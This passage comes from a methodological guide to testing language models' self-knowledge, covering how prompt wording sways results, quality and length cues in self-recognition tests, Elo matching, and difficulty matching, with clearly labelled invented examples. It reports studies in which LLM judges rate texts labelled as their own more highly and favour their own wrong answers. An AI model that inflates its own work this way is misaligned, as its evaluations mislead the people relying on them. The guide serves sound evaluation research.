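St. Amand and colleagues showed each pair twice with the texts in both orders, and each single text twice with the meanings of the digits exchanged. But in both versions of the single-text prompt, the accepting option comes first ("Answer 1 if this is your original output" or "Answer 2 if this is your original output"). A model biased towards the first option would therefore answer "yes" both times. This can't raise its accuracy, because the scoring gives equal weight to its own texts and those of others, so answering "yes" every time scores 50%, but it can inflate the share of "yes" answers. Exchanging the digits and the order of the options separately takes four versions and controls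 for bias towards either a digit or the first option.

Averaging accuracy over an item's versions doesn't make two templates comparable if the model flips its answer between versions more often under one of them. In a hypothetical test, 200 items are each shown in two versions. Under template A, the model flips on 80 items and is consistent on 120, of which it gets 90 right. It answers each flipped item correctly in one of the two versions, so its accuracy is (90 + 40)/200 = 65%. Under template B, it flips on only 20 items and gets 135 of the other 180 right, so its accuracy is (135 + 10)/200 = 72.5%. The model was right on 75% of the consistent items under both templates, so the 7.5-point gap comes entirely from flipping.

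Dropping the flipped items isn't a safe fix, since models may choose by position when they don't know the answer. Reporting each template's flip rate next to its accuracy is more informative.

### Using several wordings

Two prompts can be identical apart from the construct and still give a result that depends on the wording they share. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the effect of rewording prompts for models that grade text. For each grading prompt, they used five wordings that human reviewers considered the same task. For example, the model had to say whether a response was "understandable" in one wording and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeating a single prompt gave 0.89. Across the five wordings, the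 average is 0.40 in their main table but 0.24 in their text. Earlier studies of human annotators found that rewording the instructions lowered agreement by only 0.09 to 0.11.

In this study, yes/no questions seemed more stable by raw agreement but were less stable after correcting for chance. Wordings that were closer in meaning, by an automatic measure, didn't produce closer judgements (*r* = −0.11), so a researcher writing a self-knowledge test can't keep judgements stable just by picking the most similar paraphrase. Most of the models in the study are of an older generation. The team also ran GPT-5.1, but reported its agreement with GPT-4o rather than with itself across wordings, so it is less certain how much wording affects newer models.

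In other studies, the effect of rewording ranges from severe to mild. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far an assertive framing sways models' answers under three wordings, and found shifts of 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points. The direction was always the same, but the largest estimate was about twice the smallest. In Twi, a language of Ghana, one paraphrase cut the rate at which Qwen3-8B picked the target answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. *SyPS* (2026) found a milder effect. A request for reassurance raised sycophancy on one dataset by 0.224 in the original wording and by an average of 0.198 in two paraphrases.

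Questions about confidence show the same range. In *Look It Up* (2025), the confidence ratings that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave for 100 queries correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 between two wordings. The order of the ratings was therefore similar, but their level may have differed, because the correlation would stay high even if one wording raised every rating by 20 points. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looked for the internal components behind a small model's stated confidence. The average effect it measured was about three times as large with "How certain are you that it is correct?" as with "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?"

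Stated confidence seems more sensitive to changes in the confidence question than to changes in the answer prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives it a robustness score of 0.986 when only the answer prompt changes, and 0.913 when the confidence question changes. Studies of how the confidence question is worded need to keep the rated answer the same. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that studies that change the prompt usually change the answer too. A shift in confidence might then only mean that the model gave a better or worse answer.

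Much of this sensitivity may come from the scoring rather than the models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 templates and traced much of the variation to scoring methods, such as rigid matching that marks a correct answer wrong because it uses a synonym. The variation shrank when another model did the marking. It is therefore worth checking how many replies the scoring program fails to read under each wording. Such failures can't explain the results of Subasic and colleagues, though, where the reply was a rating or a "yes" or "no". Their study also gives a reason to be careful about using a model to do the marking, since that model is itself sensitive to the wording of its prompt.

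Repeating one prompt many times doesn't show whether a different wording would change the answer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes two similar prompts that each gave highly stable outputs across runs, but the two sets of outputs disagreed. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis as well as wording.

The remedy is to write several skeletons, perhaps five, and use each for both the test and the control. The comparison then takes place within each skeleton, where the wording matches. The percentages in this table are invented.

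| Skeleton | Authorship question | Control question | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 60 | 11 |
| 2 | 64 | 62 | 2 |
| 3 | 59 | 61 | −2 |
| 4 | 68 | 63 | 5 |
| 5 | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| Average | 64.8 | 60.8 | 4 |

A study that used only the first skeleton would report an advantage of 11 points, while one that used only the third would report none. Choosing the best-looking wording for each question separately would be worse, because comparing 71 with 58 gives a gap of 13 points that no matched pair of prompts produced. The report should give every row as well as the average, and use the statistical analysis to judge how reliable the average is.

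*AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in models' outputs, is a useful example of how to report variation across wordings. It reports each model's mean score under each wording, and the rank correlation across models and mean absolute difference for each pair of wordings. The rank correlation can be high even when the mean absolute difference is large, because the ranking stays the same if every model's score shifts by a similar amount. Mistral Large 4 scored lowest with the original prompt, at 5.16, and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five paraphrases.

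The spread in scores across wordings also needs to be compared with the differences the study is meant to measure. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), rewording moved the main score by up to 13.3 percentage points, but in each of the four combinations of model and study, the shift was smaller than the range across the four designs being compared. If rewording the prompt changes a self-knowledge score more than replacing the test question with the control does, the study provides little evidence about self-knowledge.

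### Words shared by a self-report and the behaviour

Some studies test whether a model's self-reports predict its behaviour. The self-report and behavioural prompts in these studies are supposed to differ, so shared wording is a risk. Suppose a questionnaire item reads "I would turn over many cards to win more points" and the behaviour is the number of cards the model turns over in a game. An instruction or persona that mentions large numbers could raise both scores without changing the model's general willingness to take risks.

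Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measured how much of an apparent link comes from wording of this kind. They used steering vectors in four open-weight models. Researchers typically make such a vector by giving the model two contrasting sets of text, for example instructions to take risks and instructions to avoid them, and recording the average difference in its internal activity. Adding that difference to the model's activity pushes its responses towards one side of the contrast. They measured behaviour by how many of 32 cards the model would turn over, where each card adds points until a loss card ends the round, or by how many times it would pump up a balloon that might burst. The self-reports came from two questionnaires designed for people, one on risk and one on personality.

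Only the vectors made from task instructions changed both the behaviour and the self-reports. This may reflect a shared disposition, but one instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, so its vector may have encoded "choose a large number" as much as "take risks". The team therefore built twelve more vectors from surface features. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Another contrasted sentences about 12 cards with sentences about 12 boxes, changing only the noun. Others captured rating-scale formats or agreement with the questionnaire items.

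They then purified each risk vector by removing whatever it had in common with these twelve. For a single surface direction *q* of length 1, the purified version of a vector *v* is

*v* − (*v* · *q*)*q*

and the same subtraction, repeated over a set of perpendicular directions, removes all twelve. The purified task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18 to 47%), and at every strength the team tried, what remained was no clearer than the effect of random vectors. The effect on self-reports held up better, at about two-thirds. Removing just the two directions for many cards and many pumps cut the behavioural effect to 43%, whereas removing the direction for cards against boxes left all of it. The damage came from a shared instruction to produce a large quantity, and sharing the noun "cards" was harmless.

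The purification may have removed part of the disposition along with the wording, because taking risks in this game means turning over many cards. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that the cues may express part of the intended strategy. But vectors built from the model's own choices, with no instruction text, kept 74% of their behavioural effect after the same purification, so removing the quantity directions doesn't necessarily destroy a vector's effect on behaviour.

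Checking texts for overlap, unlike purification, does not require access to a model's internal activity. Kocielnik and colleagues measured how much every source text overlapped with every questionnaire item in meaning and in words. For words they used the Jaccard index, the number of content words two texts share divided by the number of distinct content words in the two combined. They reported the worst pair as well as the average, since the average can be low even when one item is nearly copied. Most of the overlap was modest, but in one set of personality descriptions, the worst pair with the personality questionnaire scored 0.400, as high as a control text built from the questionnaire's own items.

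Prompts can also share a sentence form when their words differ. A vector derived from the risk questionnaire moved the personality scores more than the risk scores. The team thinks this is probably because a source text beginning "Act as if you're someone who" resembles a personality item beginning "I see myself as someone who".

A researcher who can only send prompts can also add a control item that shares the behaviour's wording but not its construct, such as "I like to choose large numbers", and check whether it predicts the behaviour as well as the self-report item does. Another option is to reverse the behaviour's scale by asking how many cards the model would leave face down, so that a smaller number means more risk. If the self-report still predicts risk-taking under the reversed question, a shared preference for large numbers can't explain the result.

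## Matching the texts in self-recognition tests

Even with perfectly matched wording, a model can pass a self-recognition test by applying a simple rule to the texts. The best-documented rule is the quality heuristic, claiming authorship of whichever text looks better. It works whenever the model under test writes better than the other writer.

### How far the quality heuristic can carry a score

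In this invented example, a model and a rival answer the same 100 questions. The model gets 80 right and the rival gets 40 right. The researcher shows the model all 200 answers and asks of each, "Did you write this?" The model can tell correct answers from wrong ones but cannot recognise its own, so it answers yes to every correct answer and no to every wrong one. It is therefore right about its own 80 correct answers and the rival's 60 wrong answers, and scores 140 out of 200, or 70%, without any self-recognition.

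Showing the answers in pairs doesn't help. Suppose the model picks the correct answer if only one is correct, and otherwise guesses. If *p* is the share of its own answers that are correct and *q* is the rival's share, its expected accuracy in either format is

accuracy = ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2

which is again 70% for *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.4. When the weaker model takes the same test, *p* and *q* change places and it scores 30%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score far below that suggests that the model is following a misleading cue.

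A crossed design removes the advantage. The researcher grades the answers first, then uses equal numbers from four groups: the model's correct answers, its wrong answers, the rival's correct answers and the rival's wrong answers.

| | All answers | Judged rightly by the rule | Crossed set | Judged rightly by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, correct | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Own, wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
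| Rival's, correct | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Rival's, wrong | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 140 (70%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |

Matching leaves only 80 of the 200 answers, because the model's 20 wrong answers are the smallest group and limit the size of the others.

Reporting the four groups separately shows how much authorship and correctness each affect a model's claims. In another invented case, a model claims 90% of its own correct answers, 50% of its own wrong ones, 60% of the rival's correct ones and 20% of the rival's wrong ones. Averaged over correctness, it claims 70% of its own answers and 40% of the rival's, a difference of 30 points for authorship. Averaged over authorship, it claims 75% of correct answers and 35% of wrong ones, a difference of 40 points for correctness. Its accuracy of 65% suggests that it can recognise its own answers to some extent, but correctness influences its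 claims more than authorship does.

The design has a weak point, because a model may judge its own mistakes to be correct. Suppose it judges every correct answer to be correct, along with 70% of its own wrong answers and 30% of the rival's. If it claims authorship of every answer it judges correct, it identifies the author correctly for 100% of its own correct answers, 70% of its own wrong answers, none of the rival's correct answers and 70% of the rival's wrong answers. It therefore scores 60% on a perfectly crossed set. One remedy is to ask the model in a separate prompt whether each answer is correct, and cross authorship with those verdicts instead of the answer key. Another is to take the wrong answers from questions where the model and the rival made the same mistake.

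### Studies that seemed to conflict

For two years, published studies disagreed about whether models can recognise their own text. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that they could to some extent, but the results depended on who wrote the other text. All three models they tested found it easiest to tell their own summaries from those written by people. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 struggled against GPT-4. Human annotators ranked GPT-4's summaries best and Llama 2's worst, so the quality heuristic would predict these failures. It fits GPT-4's results less well. GPT-4 told its summaries from Llama 2's no more easily than from GPT-3.5's, although the annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to Llama 2's 63% of the time and to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time.

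Also in 2024, Laine and colleagues showed models the start of a human text, had them continue it, and asked them to tell their continuation from the real one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the results as mixed, with some models scoring clearly above chance.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov et al., 2024) reached the opposite conclusion. Ten models wrote "security questions" whose answers were meant to help a model tell its own reply from another's. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then had to pick out its own answer from two, three or five. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. The models largely agreed on whose answers to pick, and the resulting ranking resembled public leaderboards, apart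 from GPT-4's position. The pattern stayed the same when the team asked each model which answer it preferred instead of which it had written.

Adding the two models' accuracies gives a quick check. If both models simply picked the answer that seemed better, and judged quality equally well, their accuracies would sum to 100%. Here they sum to 118%, an average of 59%. The excess could be due to self-recognition, but Claude 3 Opus may also have been the better judge of quality.

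Differences in length can also confound self-recognition tests. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that their model wrote longer texts than people did in three of four datasets, and that it used length to judge which texts were its own. When they cut all the texts to the same number of characters, the model lost all or much of its ability to tell its texts from those of other chat models. It could still tell them from human texts, though mostly less well than before. In the fourth dataset, where the human texts had been longer, its accuracy against human writers rose.

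However, length might not be purely a confound. The base version of the model also wrote longer texts, but it took the longer text to be someone else's. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat version may have known something true about the kind of output it produces. If so, equalising length would also stop the test from measuring that self-knowledge. Researchers should leave length alone if they are testing whether a model can pick out its texts in ordinary use, and equalise it if they are testing whether the model recognises its style. Running the test both ways shows how much of the score depends on length.

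In 2025 Bai and colleagues found almost no self-recognition. In their test with ten candidate authors, the models were right about 10–11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. The models were biased towards naming the GPT and Claude families, which is a variant of the quality heuristic. This bias favours the wrong answer when a model from any other family judges its own text. A model from a favoured family can name itself as the author of every text, and so identify all of its own texts correctly, but still score only 10% overall.

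These studies also differed in format and in who wrote the comparison texts. Laine's team showed models pairs of texts, one their own and one by a human, whereas Bai's team showed them one text at a time and took the comparison texts only from other models. Panickssery and colleagues had already found that all three models they tested did worse with single texts than with pairs. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar still described it as contested whether models can recognise their own writing.

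### Accuracy and the gap in ability

A month earlier, St. Amand and colleagues published a study that varied these choices within one experiment. They tested 21 models from seven developers on 250 prompts: 50 asking for summaries of how-to articles, 100 from everyday conversations with chatbots, 50 questions on sensitive topics and 50 coding problems. Each model answered the prompts, then judged its own answers against those of the other models, using the authorship templates already described. They tested three of the models both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations.

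To measure how much better one model is than another, the team used Elo scores from Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between two models' answers. The Elo distance is the judging model's score minus the score of the model that wrote the other text. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points to about 53%.

Recognition accuracy rose with this distance in every format. Models came close to a perfect score against much weaker rivals and fell below 50% against stronger ones. For a given model and subject domain, the distance explained between 23% and 34% of the variation in accuracy. The team fitted one straight line per format,

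*y* = *βx* + *α*<sub>g</sub>

where *y* is accuracy, *x* is the Elo distance, *β* is a slope common to all models, and *α*<sub>g</sub> is a separate starting level for each combination of model and subject domain. For a model *j* with average accuracy *ȳ*<sub>j</sub> and average distance *x̄*<sub>j</sub>, the fitted accuracy against a rival of equal Elo is

*ȳ*<sub>j</sub> − *βx̄*<sub>j</sub>

Suppose a model averages 72% accuracy against rivals it leads by an average of 80 Elo points (both figures are invented). The slope found for pairs in the user's message is 15 percentage points per 100 Elo points, so the lead accounts for 12 percentage points and the fitted accuracy at equal Elo is 60%.

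| Format | Slope, in points per 100 Elo | Average fitted accuracy at equal Elo | Configurations above 50% | Whole 95% interval above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, in the user's message | 15 | 59.9% | 21 of 23 | 17 |
| Single texts, in the user's message | 6 | 54.0% | 19 of 23 | 19 |
| Pairs, as the model's replies | 9 | 59.8% | 12 of 12 | 9 |
| Single texts, as the model's replies | 5 | 51.6% | 8 of 12 | 8 |

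(The scoring of single texts halves the scale of their slopes, so a 6 there is comparable to a 12 for pairs. One model has no Elo score, which is why the totals are 23 and 12.)

Individual models vary widely around these averages. Qwen 3.0 80B has the highest fitted accuracy for pairs in the user's message, at 78.4%, but only 51.4% for single texts. Claude Opus 4.1 does well on both, at 72.2% for pairs and 61.5% for single texts. Anyone claiming that a model can recognise its own text therefore has to specify the test format.

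These figures are the best published evidence that the quality heuristic doesn't fully explain the results, but they depend on a straight-line fit. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored well below chance against some sets of texts, yet its fitted accuracy for pairs at equal Elo is 64.3%. Its Elo score is 1211 and the next lowest in the study is 1293, so every rated rival was at least 82 points stronger, and the 64.3% comes from extending the line beyond any comparison the model actually faced. The fit also assumes the same slope for every model, though some may rely on quality more than others. St. Amand and colleagues acknowledge that the 95% intervals are too narrow, because they don't account for different models judging texts from the same rivals.

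The team compared models' judgements of authorship with their judgements of quality. The rate at which a model preferred its own text explained 61–89% of the variation in recognition accuracy for pairs of texts, depending on the subject domain, and 4–75% for single texts.

Judgements of quality may determine a model's claims of authorship, but the influence can also run the other way. A model may rate a text more highly because it recognises the text as its own, as Panickssery and colleagues proposed. A result from St. Amand's team supports this. They fine-tuned three models to recognise their own texts, then asked which text in a pair was better. The rate at which the models preferred their own text rose by a median of 25 points, although the fine-tuning had included no questions about quality. A high correlation between quality judgements and authorship claims therefore doesn't show how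 much of the recognition score is spurious.

Models do have internal signals, other than text quality, that distinguish their own text from that of other models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five chat models were about each next word while they processed answers written by all five. Each model was least uncertain on its own text. The effect grew with model size and was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters.

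*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity separated the model's news summaries from human ones almost perfectly. It worked even without the article, and both kinds of summary were only a sentence or two long. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, and a model asked about authorship may not use the same information. Ackerman and Panickssery found that their model's answers were almost unrelated to how predictable the text was to it, although it would usually have done better by relying on predictability alone.

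### What matching on Elo cost

A more direct way to remove the quality gap is to keep only rivals of about equal ability. St. Amand and colleagues tried this as an exploratory check, restricting the data to rivals within 20 Elo points of the judging model. In the unrestricted data, models with higher Elo scores were clearly better at recognising their own text in pairs, but this correlation almost vanished after the restriction.

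| Subject domain | Pairs, all rivals | Pairs, within 20 points | Single texts, all rivals | Single texts, within 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.65 | −0.47 |
| Conversation | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Sensitive questions | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| Coding | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

A strong model is mostly compared with weaker rivals, so the quality heuristic alone would make accuracy rise with ability. The drop in correlation for pairs suggests that much of the original correlation came from this heuristic. Models could still recognise their own text without any such correlation, for example if every model did so 70% of the time whatever its Elo score. Some models did stay above chance against close rivals, with Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the best for pairs.

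The restriction left so few pairs that the team describes the results as suggestive trends. Llama 3.1 8B drops out because no other rated model is within 20 points of it. A larger share of the remaining comparisons is between models from the same developer, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shared training could make such texts harder to tell apart or otherwise affect the scores, so matching on ability introduced a new confound. The team suspects that this confound partly explains the odd negative correlation for single summaries.

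Elo is also a coarse measure of quality because it reflects a model's average performance across many kinds of request. Two models with equal scores may differ widely at coding. The team did not control for length or correctness, so a model could still have used either cue to tell its own text from that of another model with the same Elo score.

Researchers can also balance the rivals instead of matching each one to the model's rating. For every rival rated 100 points below the model, they include one rated 100 points above it. If accuracy changes roughly linearly with the rating gap, the heuristic's gains and losses cancel in the average. This design keeps far more pairs than matching does, but it doesn't work for the highest-rated models, which have no stronger rivals to include.

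### Removing style and assigning authorship

Two studies of models as judges of their own work produced two controls that recognition tests could use. Both studies measured ratings or votes, not claims of authorship, so their numbers don't apply directly to recognition tests.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids personal style in the texts by having models select sentences rather than write any. Each of ten models chose the 20 most useful story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 single sentences, and did this 30 times. The wording of each sentence is the same whichever model picks it, so a judge can't rely on phrasing or polish. The choices themselves can still help identify the model. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar others named the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for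 guessing.

The ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Seven of them gave their own selections higher average ratings than those of others. But some models made better selections in everyone's eyes, and some judges were more generous than others. After the team allowed for this and left out two judges that gave nearly the same rating to everything, the advantage for a model's own selections was 0.003 points. (With those two judges included, it was 0.181.)

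A second experiment separated true authorship from stated authorship. Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the same judge had rated almost equally when no author was given. They then showed each selection labelled as "your own selection" and, in a separate prompt, as coming from "another language model", so half the labels were false. Calling a selection the judge's own raised its rating by 0.43 points on average. Whether the judge had actually made the selection changed the rating by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. For six of them, the "own" label raised ratings above the unlabelled level and the "other" label lowered ratings below it.

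Panickssery and colleagues found an early sign of this in 2024. When they swapped the source labels on one set of news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as their own, but on another set the swap had no clear effect.

The selections from this design would make good material for recognition tests. A model that could pick out its own selection from two would be relying on its knowledge of what it tends to choose, since style can't help. The label experiment also supports the earlier warning against hinting at authorship in a quality prompt.

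The pairing method is less coarse than Elo because it matches individual texts by the ratings the model under test gives them. These ratings will be biased if the model recognises and favours its own text even without a label. A text of its own that it rates 5 would then be slightly worse than a rival's text that it rates 5, so the pair would be less well matched than it seemed. Ratings from a third model are a useful cross-check.

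### A baseline of other models' mistakes

The second control is for cases where the model's own answer is the worse one. A judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right, so it may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) start from this objection to earlier work, which had taken a judge's vote for its own wrong answer as a sign of bias towards itself.

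Their baseline keeps the question and the better answer, and replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The measure of self-preference is the difference

probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for the other model's wrong answer

On one set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62.0%, which was 19.3 points above the baseline of about 43% for another model's wrong answers. When comparing news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 47.2%, which was 22.8 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that, across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline. They relied on other models to decide which answer was better in open-ended tasks such as summaries, so those results are less reliable than the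 ones for exam questions or code.

The equivalent for self-recognition is the rate at which a model labels its own wrong answers as its own, minus the rate at which it does the same for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Suppose the rates are 55% and 45%. Recognition might then explain only the 10-point difference. The 55% rate alone would suggest more recognition, because the quality heuristic predicts that the model will label wrong answers as someone else's.

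The baseline works best in tests that show the model one text at a time. In a pairs test, the model would have written neither text in the control condition, so a template stating that it wrote one of them would be false.

When wrong answers are compared in this way, a model can still judge its own mistakes to be correct. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by keeping only cases where the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The results agreed with the main ones but were less precise. This subset is especially valuable in a recognition test because agreeing with an answer no longer helps the model identify its author.

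### Choosing and preparing the texts

The choice of rival texts determines what a good score can show. If the rivals are human, a model can score well just by telling machine text from human text. The continuation task used by Laine's team has this limitation, and so does the one in the newer benchmark by Li and colleagues, where a model continues a 128-character opening and its text is shown next to the human original. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that chat training makes models' texts easy to tell from human ones but hard to tell from each other, which would explain why equalising length lowered scores so much more in one comparison than in the other. A test of self-recognition in the strict sense therefore needs other models as rivals. Some should be stronger and some weaker than the model under test, with several developers represented at each level. Results for rivals from the same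 developer as the model under test should be reported in a separate row.

Length is easiest to control while the models are writing. Davidson and colleagues repeated their test with answers limited to 100 and to 250 words. Under the same limit, though, one model may use 60 words where another uses 95. Researchers can also select pairs of equal length, which leaves the texts intact but discards many of them. Trimming keeps more texts, but it has to apply to all of them, because a text that stops mid-sentence next to a complete one is a new cue. Ackerman and Panickssery tried both selecting and trimming and got similar results. The analysis should account for any remaining differences.

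Formatting includes bullet points, headings, bold type and habits such as opening with "Certainly!" Panickssery and colleagues matched the punctuation and initial capitals of the models' summaries to those of the human ones. A more drastic method is to have another model rewrite everything in one style, as Chae and colleagues did when they repeated their label experiment with research proposals. In a recognition test, this may remove what a model would recognise. It is most informative as a second version of the test, because any drop in the score shows that recognition depended on style, while any recognition that remains must come from content.

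A refusal can immediately identify a model that refuses more often than the others. St. Amand and colleagues told the models to answer sensitive questions in substance rather than dismiss them briefly, but GPT-OSS 120B still refused most of them. Its accuracy on these questions was much better for single texts than for pairs, a difference the team attributes to the refusals. Davidson and colleagues similarly found that the highest accuracies often coincided with refusals, preambles or unusual formatting. The safest rule is to drop a question for every model if any of them refuses it. If one model refuses nearly every question in a subject domain, it is better to drop that model from the domain.

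Some answers contain the name of the model or its developer, as in "I am a Claude model trained by Anthropic". Davidson and colleagues searched for such names automatically and kept a question only if every model had an answer without one. Of 300 questions from each model, 50 to 200 remained, so a test builder should generate several times as many questions as the test needs. Names in the original request can also be a cue, and St. Amand and colleagues removed them from their conversation prompts. First-person remarks are a less obvious problem when the model's text is compared with a human's. For one of their datasets, Ackerman and Panickssery therefore used only human answers without words such as "I".

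The builder should grade the answers for correctness before assembling the test, because the crossed design needs enough answers in its smallest group. A strong model makes few mistakes on easy questions, so the builder has to include questions that the model often gets wrong. All four groups should also come from the same questions as far as possible. Otherwise the model's wrong answers will come mainly from hard questions and its correct ones from easy questions, and question difficulty will become a clue to who answered correctly. Summaries and conversation have no answer key, so blind ratings can replace grades, with equal numbers of high-rated and low-rated texts from both authors.

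## Matching how hard the items are for the model tested

A single graded answer is weak evidence of how hard an item is for a model, because the model might answer differently next time. Model-relative difficulty is the probability that a model answers an item correctly under fixed settings, so a high probability means an easy item. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) call this probability the expected success rate in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*.

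Differences in difficulty distort results most in tests of capability awareness and metacognition. As in the earlier example with 200 programming tasks, if a model always predicts success, the accuracy of its predictions equals its success rate, so it scores higher in whichever subject domain has the easier questions.

### What labels and human ratings miss

The easiest way to match difficulty is to use a label that comes with the benchmark, such as a school grade or an expert's rating. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used published results from thousands of models on six benchmarks to estimate how hard each question was for models in general. On most of the benchmarks, these estimates had little or no correlation with human measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps correlated with the estimates at 0.49 on one set of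 maths problems and at −0.08 on another.

Strong models can also solve items that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, has 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of them. Human difficulty still partly predicts model difficulty. Models in that study generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, and *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which sorts exam questions by nationwide human results, reports gaps of at least 25 points in model accuracy between its difficulty tiers. Human ratings are good enough to assemble a pool with a wide range of difficulty, but they can't show that two subject domains are equally hard for a particular model.

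Another model's results also cannot show that two sets of items are equally hard for the model tested. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of Mistral 7B that correctly answered 109 and 113 of 250 questions about humorous changes to names. One version led by about 30 points on questions whose correct option was A, and the other led by about 35 on questions whose correct option was C. The gap between these two groups of questions therefore differs by about 65 points from one version to the other, so the groups could not be equally hard for both.

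The prompt matters as well. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, measured how well an item's difficulty holds up when the wording of the instructions and the order of the options change. They report this as reliability, the share of the variation between items that reflects lasting differences and not noise. With one combination of wording and order, reliability was at most 0.65 for every model. Averaging over *K* combinations raises a reliability of *ρ*<sub>1</sub> to

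*ρ*<sub>K</sub> = *Kρ*<sub>1</sub> / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*<sub>1</sub>)

so four combinations would raise 0.65 to about 0.88. Other changes to the prompt shift a whole benchmark. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points on a set of science questions, but trailed it by 16.6 when Li and Ni put two solved examples in the prompt.

Sampling settings have similar effects. In Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), accuracy fell as the temperature rose, although the confidence signal stayed about as informative for three of the four models. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, more hidden reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on maths problems from 86.6% to 92.0%. A scorer that misses correct answers also makes items look harder than they are.

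### Measuring success and choosing bands

Success rates are stable once these settings are fixed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) compared five sessions with the same model at the same temperature and found that each problem's success rate barely moved beyond sampling noise. A researcher can therefore measure difficulty directly:

1. Fix the model version, prompt, temperature, allowance for hidden working and scoring rule. If the self-knowledge test will use several wordings, spread the samples over all of them.
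2. Have the model answer every item in the pool several times, each time in a new conversation, and record the share of correct answers.
3. Sort the items into bands by success rate, and take the same number from each band in every subject domain.
4. Have the model answer the selected items again, and use only these fresh answers to report how well the domains match.

If a model answers an item *K* times and its true success rate on that item is *p*, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*). When *p* is 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five answers, 16 with ten and 7 with 50. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem from their smaller models but only five from the largest, because of the cost.

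This invented example has 400 items in each domain and ten answers to each item.

| Success rate in the first round | History items | Chemistry items | Taken from each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| 20–39% | 25 | 60 | 25 |
| 40–59% | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| 60–79% | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 80–100% | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 240 |

In each difficulty band, the domain with fewer items limits how many can be taken from each domain. Taking the same number from each domain within every band matches the spread of difficulty as well as the average.

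Researchers without an answer key sometimes estimate how hard a question is for a model by its consistency, the share of the model's repeated answers that agree with its most common one. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used consistency scores to train models to state their confidence, but first converted the scores to match measured accuracy. The conversion is necessary because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

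### A match that comes apart on fresh samples

The fourth step guards against regression to the mean. Suppose a model averages 80% correct in domain A and 40% in domain B. The researcher samples ten answers per item, which gives a reliability of 0.7 in both domains, and keeps only the items the model got right exactly five times. The two sets now look matched at 50%.

They aren't. Most items in domain A are easy, so an item that scored 50% there is more likely to be an easier one that had bad luck than a harder one that had good luck. In domain B, the opposite holds. The expected true rate is

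domain average + reliability × (observed rate − domain average)

which gives

- domain A: 80 + 0.7 × (50 − 80) = 59%
- domain B: 40 + 0.7 × (50 − 40) = 47%

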